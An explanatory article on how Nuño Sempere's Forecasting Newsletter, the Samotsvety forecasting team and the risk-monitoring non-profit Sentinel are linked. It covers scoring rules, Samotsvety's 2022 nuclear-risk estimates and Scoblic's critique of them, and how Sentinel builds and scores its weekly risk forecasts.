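# Nuño Sempere's Forecasting Newsletter, Samotsvety and Sentinel: how the three projects connect

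## The newsletter and the basics of forecasting

Nuño Sempere is a forecaster, researcher and programmer who started or helped start three projects concerned with the probabilities of world events. The *Forecasting Newsletter* is a roughly monthly publication about prediction markets, forecasting websites and related research. Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters who enter tournaments as a team and publish joint estimates of risks such as nuclear war. Sentinel is a non-profit that watches for early signs of global catastrophes, events that could severely harm people across the world, and sends out a weekly briefing on them.

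The newsletter and Samotsvety both go back to 2020, and Sentinel to about 2024. The main dates are these:

- 30 April 2020: Sempere publishes the first issue of the newsletter.
- 2020: Samotsvety's members begin forecasting as a team.
- 7 January 2023: Sempere posts the last issue before a long pause.
- By July 2024: the newsletter is back, and Sentinel is already publishing weekly minutes.
- 17 April 2026: Sempere tells readers that he may not go on with the newsletter.
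- About May 2026: the latest issue comes out.

### Probabilities from people and from markets

In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* (2026), Sempere defined forecasting as attaching probabilities to events and revising them as evidence arrives. In judgemental forecasting, people estimate these probabilities by reasoning about the evidence rather than relying solely on a statistical model. For example, to estimate the chance that a prime minister will lose office within the year, a forecaster might start with how often prime ministers in that country have lost office in the past, then adjust for what is unusual about the current case.

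In the spring of 2020, forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public website for forecasts on mostly geopolitical questions, predicted coronavirus cases in the United States by extending the trend of the previous week or so in a straight line. They did not anticipate an upsurge in testing, and therefore in positive results, until the day before it happened. Sempere (2020), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, pointed out that a curve can look straight over a week and still be exponential over a longer period. One forecaster tried a more formal method, fitting a Gompertz curve, a standard S-shaped model of growth, and also did badly.

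A prediction market gets its probabilities from trading. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 30 cents, a trader who thinks the candidate has a 40% chance expects to gain 10 cents per contract and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. People treat the price at which trading settles as the market's probability. Kalshi and Polymarket run such markets with real money. On Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, forecasters instead enter their probabilities directly, and the sites score their accuracy.

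Market prices can stay wrong when trading is inconvenient. Sempere wrote in 2020 that a person could often make money on PredictIt, a small American market for political bets, simply by having better probabilities, because fees and the trouble of setting up an account kept others from correcting the errors. He thought the prices on one PredictIt question, about which Asian or Pacific leaders would leave office next, were too high for the unlikely outcomes. PredictIt also had to limit each contract to 5,000 traders as a condition of its operation, according to a notice Sempere quoted in the June issue of *Forecasting newsletter* (2024).

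Long waits for a payout also distort prices. A trader who is certain of an outcome two years away earns only 5 cents on a contract bought at 95 cents, and would do better with a savings account at 4%. So the contract trades for less than it should. The brokerage Interactive Brokers addressed this when it opened its own exchange for such contracts in July 2024. Sempere reported that it paid 4.83% annual interest on open positions.

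The word "superforecaster" comes from research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His Good Judgment Project won a forecasting competition set up by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and the work contributed to the book *Superforecasting*. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, awards the title, which it capitalizes, sells forecasts made by its holders and runs Good Judgment Open. Many other people use the word for anyone with an unusually accurate record, and the two uses still conflict. In 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten ran an article about AI superforecasters, and Warren Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, replied on behalf of Good Judgment that only one leaderboard, ForecastBench, compares AI forecasts with those of Superforecasters.

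### Keeping score

A single forecast is hard to judge. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, that does not prove the forecast wrong, because events with that probability fail to happen three times in ten. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 70% of the events that a forecaster gave a 70% chance should have happened.

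Good calibration does not take much knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about that day's weather. A good overall figure also doesn't show which kinds of question a forecaster is good at. In the June 2024 issue, Sempere linked to Colin Fraser's analysis of election forecasts by the website 538. Fraser found that the site's good calibration came mostly from its forecasts of House races, and partly from statistical artefacts. A reader who trusted its presidential forecasts because of that overall record would have been relying mostly on evidence from House races.

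The Brier score rewards calibration and boldness together. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a ceasefire will hold until the end of the month. If it holds, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it breaks down, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and the forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions.

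Squaring the gap has a useful consequence: forecasters do best by stating what they believe. If the true chance of the event is q, the score that a forecast of p will get on average is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term depends only on the world, so the forecaster can reduce only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q. Moving a forecast away from q, whether towards 50% to look prudent or towards 100% to look decisive, makes the expected score worse.

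There are two conventions, which give different scores for the same forecast. Some platforms, including Good Judgment Open, add the squared errors for both outcomes, "yes" and "no". In the ceasefire example, the forecaster implicitly gave a breakdown a 30% chance, so if the ceasefire holds, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. On yes-or-no questions, this method always doubles the score.

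| Forecast | What happened | (p − o)² | Sum over both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Event happened | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 70% | Event did not happen | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 50% | Either | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | Event did not happen | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A score of 0.25 therefore means no better than a coin toss on one site and respectable forecasting on another. Anyone comparing scores from different sources first has to check which formula each one uses.

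Even with the same formula, a forecaster who answers easy questions will get a lower (better) score than an equally good one who answers hard questions. A relative Brier score addresses this by comparing a forecaster's score with other people's scores on the same questions. On INFER, a tournament platform formerly called CSET-Foretell, a more negative relative score is better. Samotsvety's reputation rests largely on its relative Brier scores.

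### What an issue contained

Sempere drafted the first issue under a different title, *Whatever happened to forecasting?* (2020), with a Mailchimp sign-up form. In the draft he promised at least three more issues, then raised the number to five. He published the issue on 30 April 2020 as a digest with "a focus on experimental forecasting", and called the newsletter itself an experiment.

Most of that issue covered forecasting platforms one by one, with their news and some of their current forecasts. For example, traders on PredictIt gave a 17% chance of a Scottish independence referendum, and forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave a 70% chance of famine. Replication Markets, where volunteers forecast whether the results of scientific studies would hold up when repeated, had started its sixth round. A long list of links to news articles followed, most of them about the pandemic, and then a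 shorter list of essays and interviews.

Sempere added his own commentary to the links he collected. He tried a new cryptocurrency-based market for coronavirus questions and reported that he had failed to complete a transaction after about half an hour. He marked every mention of Foretold, a platform with which he had a conflict of interest. He called a Forbes article "terrible, terrible" because its writer had declared humans to be bad at forecasting and then predicted, with extreme confidence, that Covid would bring no social changes.

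Sempere also often gave his opinions as probabilities, and he defended two of them in the August 2022 issue of *Forecasting Newsletter*. PredictIt had just lost the regulatory permission under which it operated, and Polymarket had run into trouble earlier. Sempere had estimated a 60% chance that Kalshi, a competitor of both, had caused Polymarket's difficulties and a 40% chance that it had caused PredictIt's. After some readers objected, he replied that a simple calculation from Laplace's law, a rule for estimating how likely something is from how often it has happened, suggested that the probability was higher still. This was speculation about a company's conduct, and a rule that only counts past cases cannot show that Kalshi did anything. But giving probabilities let readers see how sure he was and dispute his estimates.

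Sempere also wrote longer pieces between the regular issues. *Forecasting*, a page on his website, lists reviews of 2020 and 2021, a study of where the money in forecasting comes from and goes, and a post-mortem on the fall of Kabul that he kept for paying subscribers.

### Its readers, and how it changed

The first readers were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Sempere opened the first issue by explaining why forecasting should matter to them. He wrote that some items, such as forecasts of famine, were directly relevant, and that forecasting itself might become a powerful tool for improving the world. He posted the newsletter on the movement's online forum and on Substack, a publishing platform.

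The newsletter's audience then grew beyond that circle, passing 1,000 subscribers in the spring of 2022 with help from a mention in one of Spain's most-read newspapers. Sempere wrote an introduction to forecasting for his new Spanish readers and advised them to start on Metaculus and avoid real-money markets until they had proved to be good at forecasting. In the December 2025 issue, *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025), he put the readership at "a few thousand". Reletter, a directory of newsletters, showed only tens of paid subscribers in its *Forecasting* entry in late November 2026.

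Forecasting also changed while Sempere was covering it. In 2020 much of the news came from research projects and from websites where no money was at stake. By December 2025 Kalshi had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $11 billion, and that month's issue had a section, "Lawfare", on the fights over whether such companies may offer what look like sports bets. The issue opened with an editorial, followed by platform news, a miscellany with a few lines on Sentinel, research, law and a quotation. In the editorial, Sempere compared philanthropic grants for people who build forecasting tools, which could take months to arrive, with the weekly developer competitions that Kalshi and Polymarket had begun to hold.

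The newsletter's description on Substack reflects this turn towards the industry. *What is this about?* (Sempere, 2020) describes a newsletter on prediction markets and forecasting platforms that covers "what they're up to, where they are going, and what they should be doing".

In 2026 the newsletter shifted from digests to essays. Sempere (2026) wrote in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* that, after years of compiling facts about forecasting, he had noticed that readers were most interested in his opinions, which he also found most worth writing. The next issue moved even further from prediction markets. Its title lists vignettes from his life, the mathematics of romance, a comparison of Saudi Arabia with the United Arab Emirates, and cheap Chinese watches.

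### The pause, the return and the latest issue

Sempere writes in his current profile on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had abandoned the newsletter but has recently restarted it. An older profile, which survives on a mirror of the forum LessWrong, is out of date. In it, he describes himself as working at his own consultancy and says that he stopped writing the newsletter "as the value of my time rose".

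The pause began in January 2023. On January 7, Sempere posted an issue on his blog covering November and December 2022. His list of 2023 blog posts, which runs to about August, includes no other newsletter issue. The list omits anything he may have published only on Substack, so it is not conclusive on its own, but it is consistent with what he wrote in the older profile.

Sempere was publishing the newsletter again by July 2024. In the June 2024 issue, he mentions that trading at Interactive Brokers' new exchange had begun the day before, on Monday 8 July. This was probably not the first issue after the break. He wrote that he had "continued" to run Sentinel and that readers might have noticed that paid subscriptions had been off for a while. Both remarks seem to suggest that readers had been getting the newsletter again for some time. Based on these dates, the gap lasted at most eighteen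 months.

The latest issue is III/2026. In late November 2026, Reletter, a newsletter directory, listed it as six months old, so it probably came out around May. Reletter still classed the newsletter as active and monthly, with 64 issues. In the previous issue, dated 17 April, Sempere told readers he was trying to work out whether he wanted to continue, and that paid subscriptions would help him decide.

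## How Samotsvety's work led to Sentinel

Misha Yagudin, Sempere and Eli Lifland were the main founders of Samotsvety, according to *Samotsvety Forecasting*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. They named it after a Soviet rock band and met regularly to debate questions on the tournament platform INFER. By April 2024, Samotsvety's track-record page listed 16 members, half of whom held Good Judgment's Superforecaster title.

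The members talk on Slack during the week and meet on Saturdays. Dylan Matthews of Vox sat in on one meeting for a profile, which (Roughly) Daily excerpted in *Prediction is very difficult, especially if it's about the future* (2024). Each member estimated the probability that China would control at least half of Taiwan's territory by 2030, and the estimates ranged from 8% to 24%.

In INFER's 2020 season, the three founders had a relative Brier score of −0.912 as a team (more negative is better), against −0.062 for the next team. In 2021 they scored −3.259, against −0.889. An older copy of the track record, which Sempere keeps in his code repository, gives −2.43 against −1.039 for 2021, which is still a clear win for Samotsvety. Neither version explains the change, though late-closing questions might account for it.

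### What the tournament record can show

A season's score averages results on many questions that resolve fairly soon. Winning two seasons in a row by wide margins is hard to attribute to luck, and is good evidence that the team looks up the right base rates and reacts sensibly to news. It is much weaker evidence that the team can forecast events that almost never happen.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.067% chance of a nuclear exchange next month and another gives 0.67%. If no exchange happens, they score about 0.0000004 and 0.00004. Both scores are practically perfect, although one forecaster thinks the danger is ten times greater. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Ukraine Post #8* that scoring rules and bets are essentially useless for nuclear war. Saying "I was right" means nothing, though people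 can go back and check the reasoning.

Rankings can also reflect very few bets. Samotsvety acknowledged on its track-record page that it ranked fourth on Insight Prediction, a real-money market, in September 2022 because of a single large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine.

### The risk of dying in London

After the invasion, some effective altruists wondered whether to leave major cities. Between 6 and 10 March, Samotsvety (2022) collected estimates from eight forecasters, five of them then members, of the chance that someone in London would die in a nuclear explosion in the next month. The group broke the question into four steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

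- Russia and NATO fight a nuclear exchange that kills at least one person in the next month: 0.067%.
- A nuclear weapon hits London: 18%.
- Well-informed people do not manage to get out beforehand: 25%.
- A person who is still there dies: 78%.

Multiplying them gives

0.067% × 18% × 25% × 78% ≈ 0.0024%

or about 24 micromorts. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The figure covers one month. For someone with 50 years left to live, it amounts to an expected loss of about ten hours, and Samotsvety did not recommend leaving, because moving out would cost more than that in hassle and lost work.

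Sempere published his own model, which shows where a number like 0.067% can come from. He started from Laplace's law, which puts the chance of a first occurrence at 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. Counting from 1953 gave 1/71, or 1.4% a year, which is about 0.12% a month. He then halved the monthly figure to 0.06% because he thought the rule tends to overestimate. Both the starting year and the halving were judgements.

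How the forecasts were combined mattered even more. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers, then took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, which means multiplying the n odds together and taking the nth root. With all eight forecasts included, the result was 3.1 micromorts instead of 24, because one forecaster's answer was close to zero and a geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny values.

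The estimate spread quickly but lost some precision. Samotsvety's *Media mentions* page includes a CNN article that gave a 0.8% chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon against London before February 2023. The group pointed out in a footnote that 0.8% was its annualised figure for any deadly exchange between Russia and NATO; a nuclear strike on London was a separate and much less likely step.

### Scoblic's objections

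On 26 March, J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear security researcher at the think tank New America, published a critique titled *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* (Scoblic, 2022). He had worked on the Senate's approval of New START, the US–Russian arms control treaty. He reluctantly gave his own numbers so that readers could see where he and the forecasters disagreed. He started with an extra step, putting the chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year at 5% and the chance that such a war would turn nuclear at 25%. Together, these give a 1.25% chance of nuclear war per year, or about 0.10% per month.

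| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| A weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| Informed people do not get out | 25% | 70% |
| A person still there dies | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of death in the next month | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Scoblic's total is about 370 micromorts, 15 times Samotsvety's. They disagree most over London. Samotsvety's 18% chance of a strike there implies an 82% chance that a nuclear war between Russia and NATO would stop short of the city. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War over whether anyone can control escalation once nuclear weapons are in use, and Scoblic thought the forecasters had taken a confident position on an open question. Russian doctrine calls for strikes on political centres, and London is one. Scoblic also found that Samotsvety cited "new de-escalation methods" as a reason for optimism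 but linked to a page on the Washington-Moscow hotline, which was set up in 1963.

He also objected to measuring the risk of nuclear war in lost hours. He wrote that this makes the apocalypse sound like losing time to a short daily nap, and that policymakers would either dismiss such a forecast or take a small percentage as permission to ignore the danger.

Yagudin and Sempere replied for Samotsvety that two corrections would close most of the gap. First, they said their readers would leave London at early warning signs, well before a nuclear war had started, which accounted for a factor of about three. Second, Scoblic had started from the researcher Luisa Rodríguez's estimate of a 0.38% annual chance of a US–Russian nuclear exchange, which used a simple average. Using the geometric mean of odds instead lowered it to 0.13%. Scoblic accepted that the second correction would lower his estimate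 somewhat. He said he had read the question as being about people who leave only after nuclear war has begun, and agreed that leaving earlier would make escape much more likely.

Samotsvety and Scoblic still disagreed about escalation. Even with Samotsvety's figures for the exchange and for escape, Scoblic's chain gives about 85 micromorts, three and a half times Samotsvety's result. Yagudin and Sempere argued that a question's difficulty is not a reason to answer near 50%. With four possible outcomes (an isolated accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, and escalation to places like London), they said, a forecaster who knew nothing would give each one 25%, and fear of retaliation against Moscow should put the last one below that.

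Scoblic answered that the result depends on how one lists the possible outcomes. Splitting "containment" into three outcomes (one battlefield, one region or all of Ukraine) would make escalation look less likely without any new evidence. This is a good objection to any estimate that starts by giving each outcome equal probability. He also asked whether anyone had tested such methods on rare events.

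### The October update

By the autumn Russia was losing ground, and Vladimir Putin had declared occupied Ukrainian territories to be part of Russia. On 3 October Samotsvety (2022) published new estimates for a series of steps, starting with nuclear use inside Ukraine. The forecasters gave two estimates for each step, one allowing up to a month and the other up to a year.

| Step | Up to a month each | Up to a year each |
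|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% |
| Nuclear conflict then spreads beyond Ukraine | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| A weapon then hits London | 14% | 23% |
| All three happen | 0.02% | 0.36% |

The windows follow one another, so the 0.36% risk of London being hit covers almost three years from the forecast rather than one. Samotsvety advised people to leave major cities if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

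The forecasters' answers were inconsistent. When asked directly for the chance of a strike on London in October, they gave 0.066%. The monthly chain gave 0.019%, though it allowed more time and so should have given a higher figure. Sempere wrote that a threefold difference is fairly normal for events below 1%, and that he trusted the chain more. A day after publication, the group also corrected an error in how it had combined the forecasts.

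Sempere was uneasy about how far his own view had moved since March. He took it as a sign that his earlier probability had not allowed for future bad news, and concluded that the group should give probabilities closer to 50%. Other members disagreed, since the March forecast had covered only one month. He also regretted not deferring more to a former senior US official who had given him a 20% chance of Russian nuclear use by the end of the year. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in the following year, which was the more likely outcome under a 16% forecast, as it would have been under 5% or 30%.

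### Why Sempere started Sentinel

In a history of Sentinel on its website, written around mid-2024, Sempere gave the response to the nuclear estimates as one of his reasons for starting the project. People told him they had used the numbers to make decisions, and he thought this might be an early proof of concept.

Sentinel's design came from ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, which Kulveit and Leech (2022) proposed in April 2022 in *Case for emergency response teams*. Jan Kulveit had helped launch Epidemic Forecasting, a Covid research and policy effort in which Sempere took part. He and Gavin Leech wanted 30 to 50 "reservists" who could drop their jobs at two days' notice, a legal entity that would stay inactive between crises, yearly exercises of one to two weeks, and someone to monitor world events and decide when to call in the reservists. By October they had seed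 funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, but the project then collapsed.

Sempere had also seen what forecasting could not do without such a team. He and Yagudin saw the invasion of Ukraine coming about two weeks ahead and made around $19,000 on prediction markets, but they were disappointed that they had not helped enough people leave Ukraine or Russia, and had not affected the outcome or prepared for it. This one case supports the claim that good forecasters can sometimes see a disaster coming. It does not show that a warning would have helped anybody, and Sempere did not say that it would have.

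His third reason was that he had grown more pessimistic about forecasting the effects of artificial intelligence. He was confident that AI would matter a great deal but not about how, and forecasting works badly when nobody knows which question to ask. It works much better over short periods, and a group that watched for trouble weeks or months away would not need to know in advance what form the trouble would take.

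At the end of 2023, Sempere asked for money to revive the idea in *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, posted on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. He argued that the earlier attempts had gone wrong partly because they sought large grants from slow funders, and proposed to start small and contribute his own money and time. He called the project "a bet on variance" because it would look better the more surprising the future turned out to be. Joel Becker, Isaak Freeman and Leech gave early funding. Becker worried that the team might raise an alarm and nobody would respond, a concern that recalls the Ukraine bets.

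Sentinel inherited only part of ALERT. ALERT lost most of its original reservists when it asked them to sign up again through a new form. Sempere first kept the ALERT name, then changed it to Sentinel after Kulveit insisted. Nathaniel Cooke, an early collaborator, left because he wanted more democratic decisions, while Sempere preferred to delegate quickly. The forecasting side went more smoothly. Sempere recruited the forecasters, ran the team for a few weeks and then let them take turns leading it.

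Linch Zhang's *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (March 2022) is another proposal that closely resembles Sentinel. It described an organisation of 50 to 1,000 people that would work somewhat like a hedge fund, turning large amounts of data into short-range forecasts. "Signal teams" would look for changes in the news, and "hot teams" would revise the probabilities within a day. One variant added a crisis response unit, because some effective altruists had foreseen the war in Ukraine and bet on it without planning evacuations. Zhang cited Samotsvety's nuclear forecasts as an earlier example of such work and thanked Yagudin and Lifland for comments.

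That shows Samotsvety's influence on Zhang, but there is no comparable evidence of the reverse. Sempere's history does not mention the proposal, and *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024) recommended it only as further reading. It is safer to treat the proposal as a parallel effort by someone in the same circle who had drawn the same lesson from Ukraine.

### The people in both groups

Sentinel's foresight team, the part-time forecasters who put probabilities on the week's risks, came entirely from Samotsvety at first. In August 2024 it had four members:

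- Nuño Sempere
- Vidur Kapur, a former biosecurity researcher
- Lisa M., a professional forecaster on INFER
- a policy researcher at ControlAI, a non-profit concerned with AI risks

Rai Sur joined as Sentinel's other co-founder and ran the emergency side. Sempere and Sur described the project at that stage as "Samotsvety augmented with reservists", and they used Samotsvety's record on INFER to argue for funding. When a supporter called Samotsvety by far the best forecasting team in the world, Sempere replied that this was overstated and named three other good groups.

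Samotsvety remained a separate group after Sentinel was founded. In October 2024, seven of its forecasters published a post giving probabilities for catastrophes that would kill more than a million people in a year. The post ended by discussing what the probabilities meant for Sentinel's work.

### Where the newsletter comes in

In his history, Sempere does not name the *Forecasting Newsletter* as a reason for starting Sentinel. The dates don't suggest that it was one either, since he asked for funding at the end of 2023, apparently during the newsletter's long pause.

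The newsletter spread the work of both groups. It carried the March 2022 estimate as a separate issue, *Nuclear Risk Forecasts* (2022). The regular March issue linked to Zhang's proposal, and the April issue to the one by Kulveit and Leech, so subscribers could read about both ideas more than a year before Sempere took up one of them. In 2024 the newsletter's Substack published *A Gentle Introduction to Risk Frameworks Beyond Forecasting*, which came out of Sempere's collaboration with Cooke at Sentinel.

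Compiling the newsletter may have helped Sempere keep track of such proposals, but that is an inference. Through Epidemic Forecasting, he already knew the people and ideas behind ALERT.

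## How Sentinel produces its weekly risk briefing

Sentinel publishes its briefing, the *Global Risks Weekly Roundup*, on Mondays. Each issue opens with a summary that places the team's probabilities directly under the related news. Longer sections follow on geopolitics, the economy and technology, and some weeks also on disease or the climate. Sentinel also releases narrated issues as a podcast, *Sentinel Minutes* (Sentinel, 2026).

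A coloured symbol in the title gives a rough level of alert, but it is hard to interpret. When a reader asked whether one week's yellow referred to the conflict with Iran, Sentinel replied that it did, but that the codes were "a bit undefined". *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026), issue 26 of the year, went out around the end of June with a green symbol.

### Collecting and filtering the news

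Sentinel starts with far more news than a few part-time forecasters could read. In 2024, Sempere and Sur put the volume at about two million items a week, and Sentinel tells its subscribers that it goes through "millions". Language models make a first selection, which the forecasters then look at.

Sur and Sempere (2025) described the tools in a fundraising post in *Sentinel* that November. General news goes through one program, whose code is public. Tweets need a separate one because they come from many small sources. The team had also recently begun to read Reddit and wanted to follow about 100,000 of its forums for early signs of AI incidents, new diseases or unrest. A shallow reading cost about 50 cents per forum, so reading all of them once would cost about $50,000. To save money, the team was using a cheap model to read everything first and select what a more expensive one would read.

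This filter can make mistakes that accuracy scores don't capture. If a model discards the first reports of an outbreak, the forecasters never see them and nobody writes a question about the outbreak, so there is no forecast to score.

The forecasters discuss the remaining news, turn some of it into questions with deadlines, and give their own probabilities. In July 2026 Sentinel listed five forecasters: Lisa M., Vidur Kapur, Tolga Bilge, Leif Sigrúnsson and Sempere. Sur and Sempere wrote in 2025 that about half the team leaned left and half right, which they thought made the team's warnings more credible to readers on the right.

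### A worked example: issue 16 of 2026

On 20 April 2026, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026) reported that the AI company Anthropic had restricted its model Claude Mythos to selected technology and security firms because it considered a public release too dangerous. It also reported that the Bank of England and German banks were examining what such models could do to the financial system. In light of this news, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 14% chance (5% to 25%) that a cyberattack or campaign of attacks would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year.

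The forecasters cited Mydoom, Klez and Sobig, three email worms from the early 2000s, as precedents. Three such attacks in the 26 years since 2000 would be about 12% a year. So 14% is only slightly above a simple historical rate, though all three worms are more than 20 years old. Sempere did not explain how much weight the forecasters gave these precedents.

The team also gave a 1.6% chance that an attack would make the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, fall by at least 27% within ten trading days. It estimated that the worst 5% of outcomes would cause at least $78 billion in damage, with individual answers from $10 billion to $300 billion. Sempere added that the median was $100 billion. He presumably meant the middle answer among the forecasters, because the median of a distribution cannot be above its 95th percentile.

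### What the brackets mean

Sentinel confirmed in a reply to a reader that the main figure in a forecast like "14% (5% to 25%)" is the geometric mean of the team's individual forecasts, and that the brackets hold the lowest and highest of them. The range is therefore the spread of opinion within the team, not a confidence interval. In this case, one forecaster put the chance of a $15 billion attack at 5%, and another put it at 25%.

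A second forecast in issue 16 confirms this. Virginia had just joined the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement between US states to give their presidential electors to whoever wins the most votes nationwide. The compact takes effect once its members hold 270 electoral votes, and they had 222. The forecasters put the chance of a US civil war by 2030 at 2% (0.5% to 7%) if the compact reached 270 and stood, and at 1.6% (0.45% to 3.5%) if it did not reach 270. Sempere noted that one forecaster had gone from 2.5% to 7%. The top of the range is also 7%, so the range includes even the most extreme answer.

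That one person can account for the whole difference between 1.6% and 2%. Suppose all five forecasters answered, one of them multiplied their estimate by 2.8 (from 2.5% to 7%), and the others changed nothing. The geometric mean then rises by a factor of

2.8^(1/5) ≈ 1.23

and 1.6% × 1.23 is about 2.0%. From the headline figures, it looks as if the team thought the compact slightly dangerous. More probably, one member thought it very dangerous and the rest saw almost no effect.

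Samotsvety averaged odds in its 2022 nuclear forecasts, whereas Sentinel's reply mentions only "the geometric mean", without specifying odds or probabilities. The two methods barely differ for rare events, but the choice matters more at high probabilities. If the team averages the probabilities themselves, its results can be inconsistent. For example, if two forecasters give an event 50% and 90%, the geometric mean is 67%. The geometric mean of their chances that it will *not* happen, 50% and 10%, is 22%, so the two results add up to 89% instead of 100%. Using the geometric mean of the odds gives 75% and 25%.

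Sentinel sometimes publishes confidence intervals and labels them as such. On 25 May 2026, the team gave a 90% confidence interval of 870 to 18,000 suspected deaths from an Ebola outbreak by the end of June. A week earlier, its central estimate for recorded deaths by 13 June had been 208, with 185 to 230 in brackets. The bracketed range only shows that the forecasters' central estimates were close together. The number of suspected deaths passed 200 within a week. Sentinel reported slower growth in early June, but if suspected deaths count as recorded deaths, 208 was probably too low.

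Wide brackets can be more informative because they show readers that there is an argument to follow. On *The Sentinel Podcast*, Sur had three of the forecasters discuss why they disagreed so much about regime change in Iran.

The published numbers also contain mistakes. In issue 15, the team corrected its median date for the arrival of superintelligence from 2039 to 2031. The podcast summary of that issue gives a 65% chance that Israel would carry out fewer than 30 airstrikes in part of Lebanon in June, while the written version gives 48%, so anyone scoring these forecasts has to choose which version to use.

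### How accurate the forecasts are

In November 2025 Sur and Sempere reported a Brier score of 0.1777 for Sentinel. They also published a calibration chart. Readers have since asked for such figures regularly.

Sentinel did better than the 0.25 someone would score by always answering 50%, but that score is easy to beat. If only one in five of the events happened, someone who always answered 20% would score 0.16, which is better than Sentinel's score.

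But even a forecaster who knew the true chance of every event could score 0.1777. If that chance is q, the forecaster scores q(1 − q) on average, which is 0.177 for events with a 23% chance.

Sur and Sempere acknowledged that they did not select questions for difficulty and that it was unclear what to compare the score with. They suggested Metaculus's record on AI questions as one possibility. Across all subjects, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 for the site's own predictions and 0.127 for those of its community. Both are better than Sentinel's score, but they come from different questions and are averaged over the whole time each question was open, including the final days, when the answer may be nearly certain.

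The comparison could also change with the scoring scale, which Sur and Sempere did not specify. If they added the errors for "yes" and "no", Sentinel's score would be 0.089 on the usual scale. But their suggestion of Metaculus makes it more likely that they used the usual scale.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a friendlier unit, the Brier Index:

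(1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Perfect foresight scores 100%, and always answering 50% scores 50%. Sentinel's score converts to about 58%, compared with 70.6% for superforecasters on the benchmark ForecastBench. The conversion makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't adjust for the difference in questions.

### The war with Iran, and some misses

On 23 February 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 38% chance that the United States would strike Iran by 8 March, 66% by the end of March and 79% by the end of June. The United States and Israel jointly attacked Iran five days later, on 28 February, as Cornwell (2026) reported for Reuters.

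| Date of forecast | Event | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Feb 2026 | US strikes Iran by 8 March | 38% | Yes | 0.38 |
| 23 Feb 2026 | US strikes Iran by end of March | 66% | Yes | 0.12 |
| 23 Feb 2026 | US strikes Iran by end of June | 79% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 3 Nov 2025 | US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December | 52% | No | 0.27 |
| 6 April 2026 | Fidesz wins the Hungarian election | 44% | No | 0.19 |

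The three Iran forecasts have an average score of 0.18, almost exactly Sentinel's overall score. One event settled all three, so they are not separate successes. If the United States had held back until July, all three would have failed, with an average score of 0.40.

The forecast for 8 March scored worse than a coin toss, though better than a forecast of 5%, which would have scored 0.90. It may still have been the most useful of the three, because a reader in the region who learned that Monday of a 38% chance of an attack within two weeks had good reason to leave or put off a trip.

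The Venezuela forecast was closer to a false alarm. Sentinel gave a 52% chance (36% to 65%) of an American airstrike there before December 2025, down from 61% the week before. No strike came by the deadline, but the United States did attack Venezuela in early January 2026.

In Hungary they leaned only slightly towards the correct result, and Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost to an opposition that won a two-thirds majority.

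Other forecasts are hard to score. On 6 April 2026 the team gave a 20% chance that the United States and Israel would end hostilities against Iran by 21 April. Washington and Tehran agreed to a two-week ceasefire the next day, but the United States then blockaded Iran's ports. Whether a truce with a blockade counts as an end to hostilities depends on the wording of the question. These cases show that Sentinel can give useful warnings, but they are too few and too selective to show how often it does.

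### Whether AI could make the forecasts

Sentinel already relies on language models to find news, and they might be able to supply the probabilities too. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

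For this comparison, the institute extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is relevant to Sentinel, whose forecasters work as a team and revisit the same subjects week after week.

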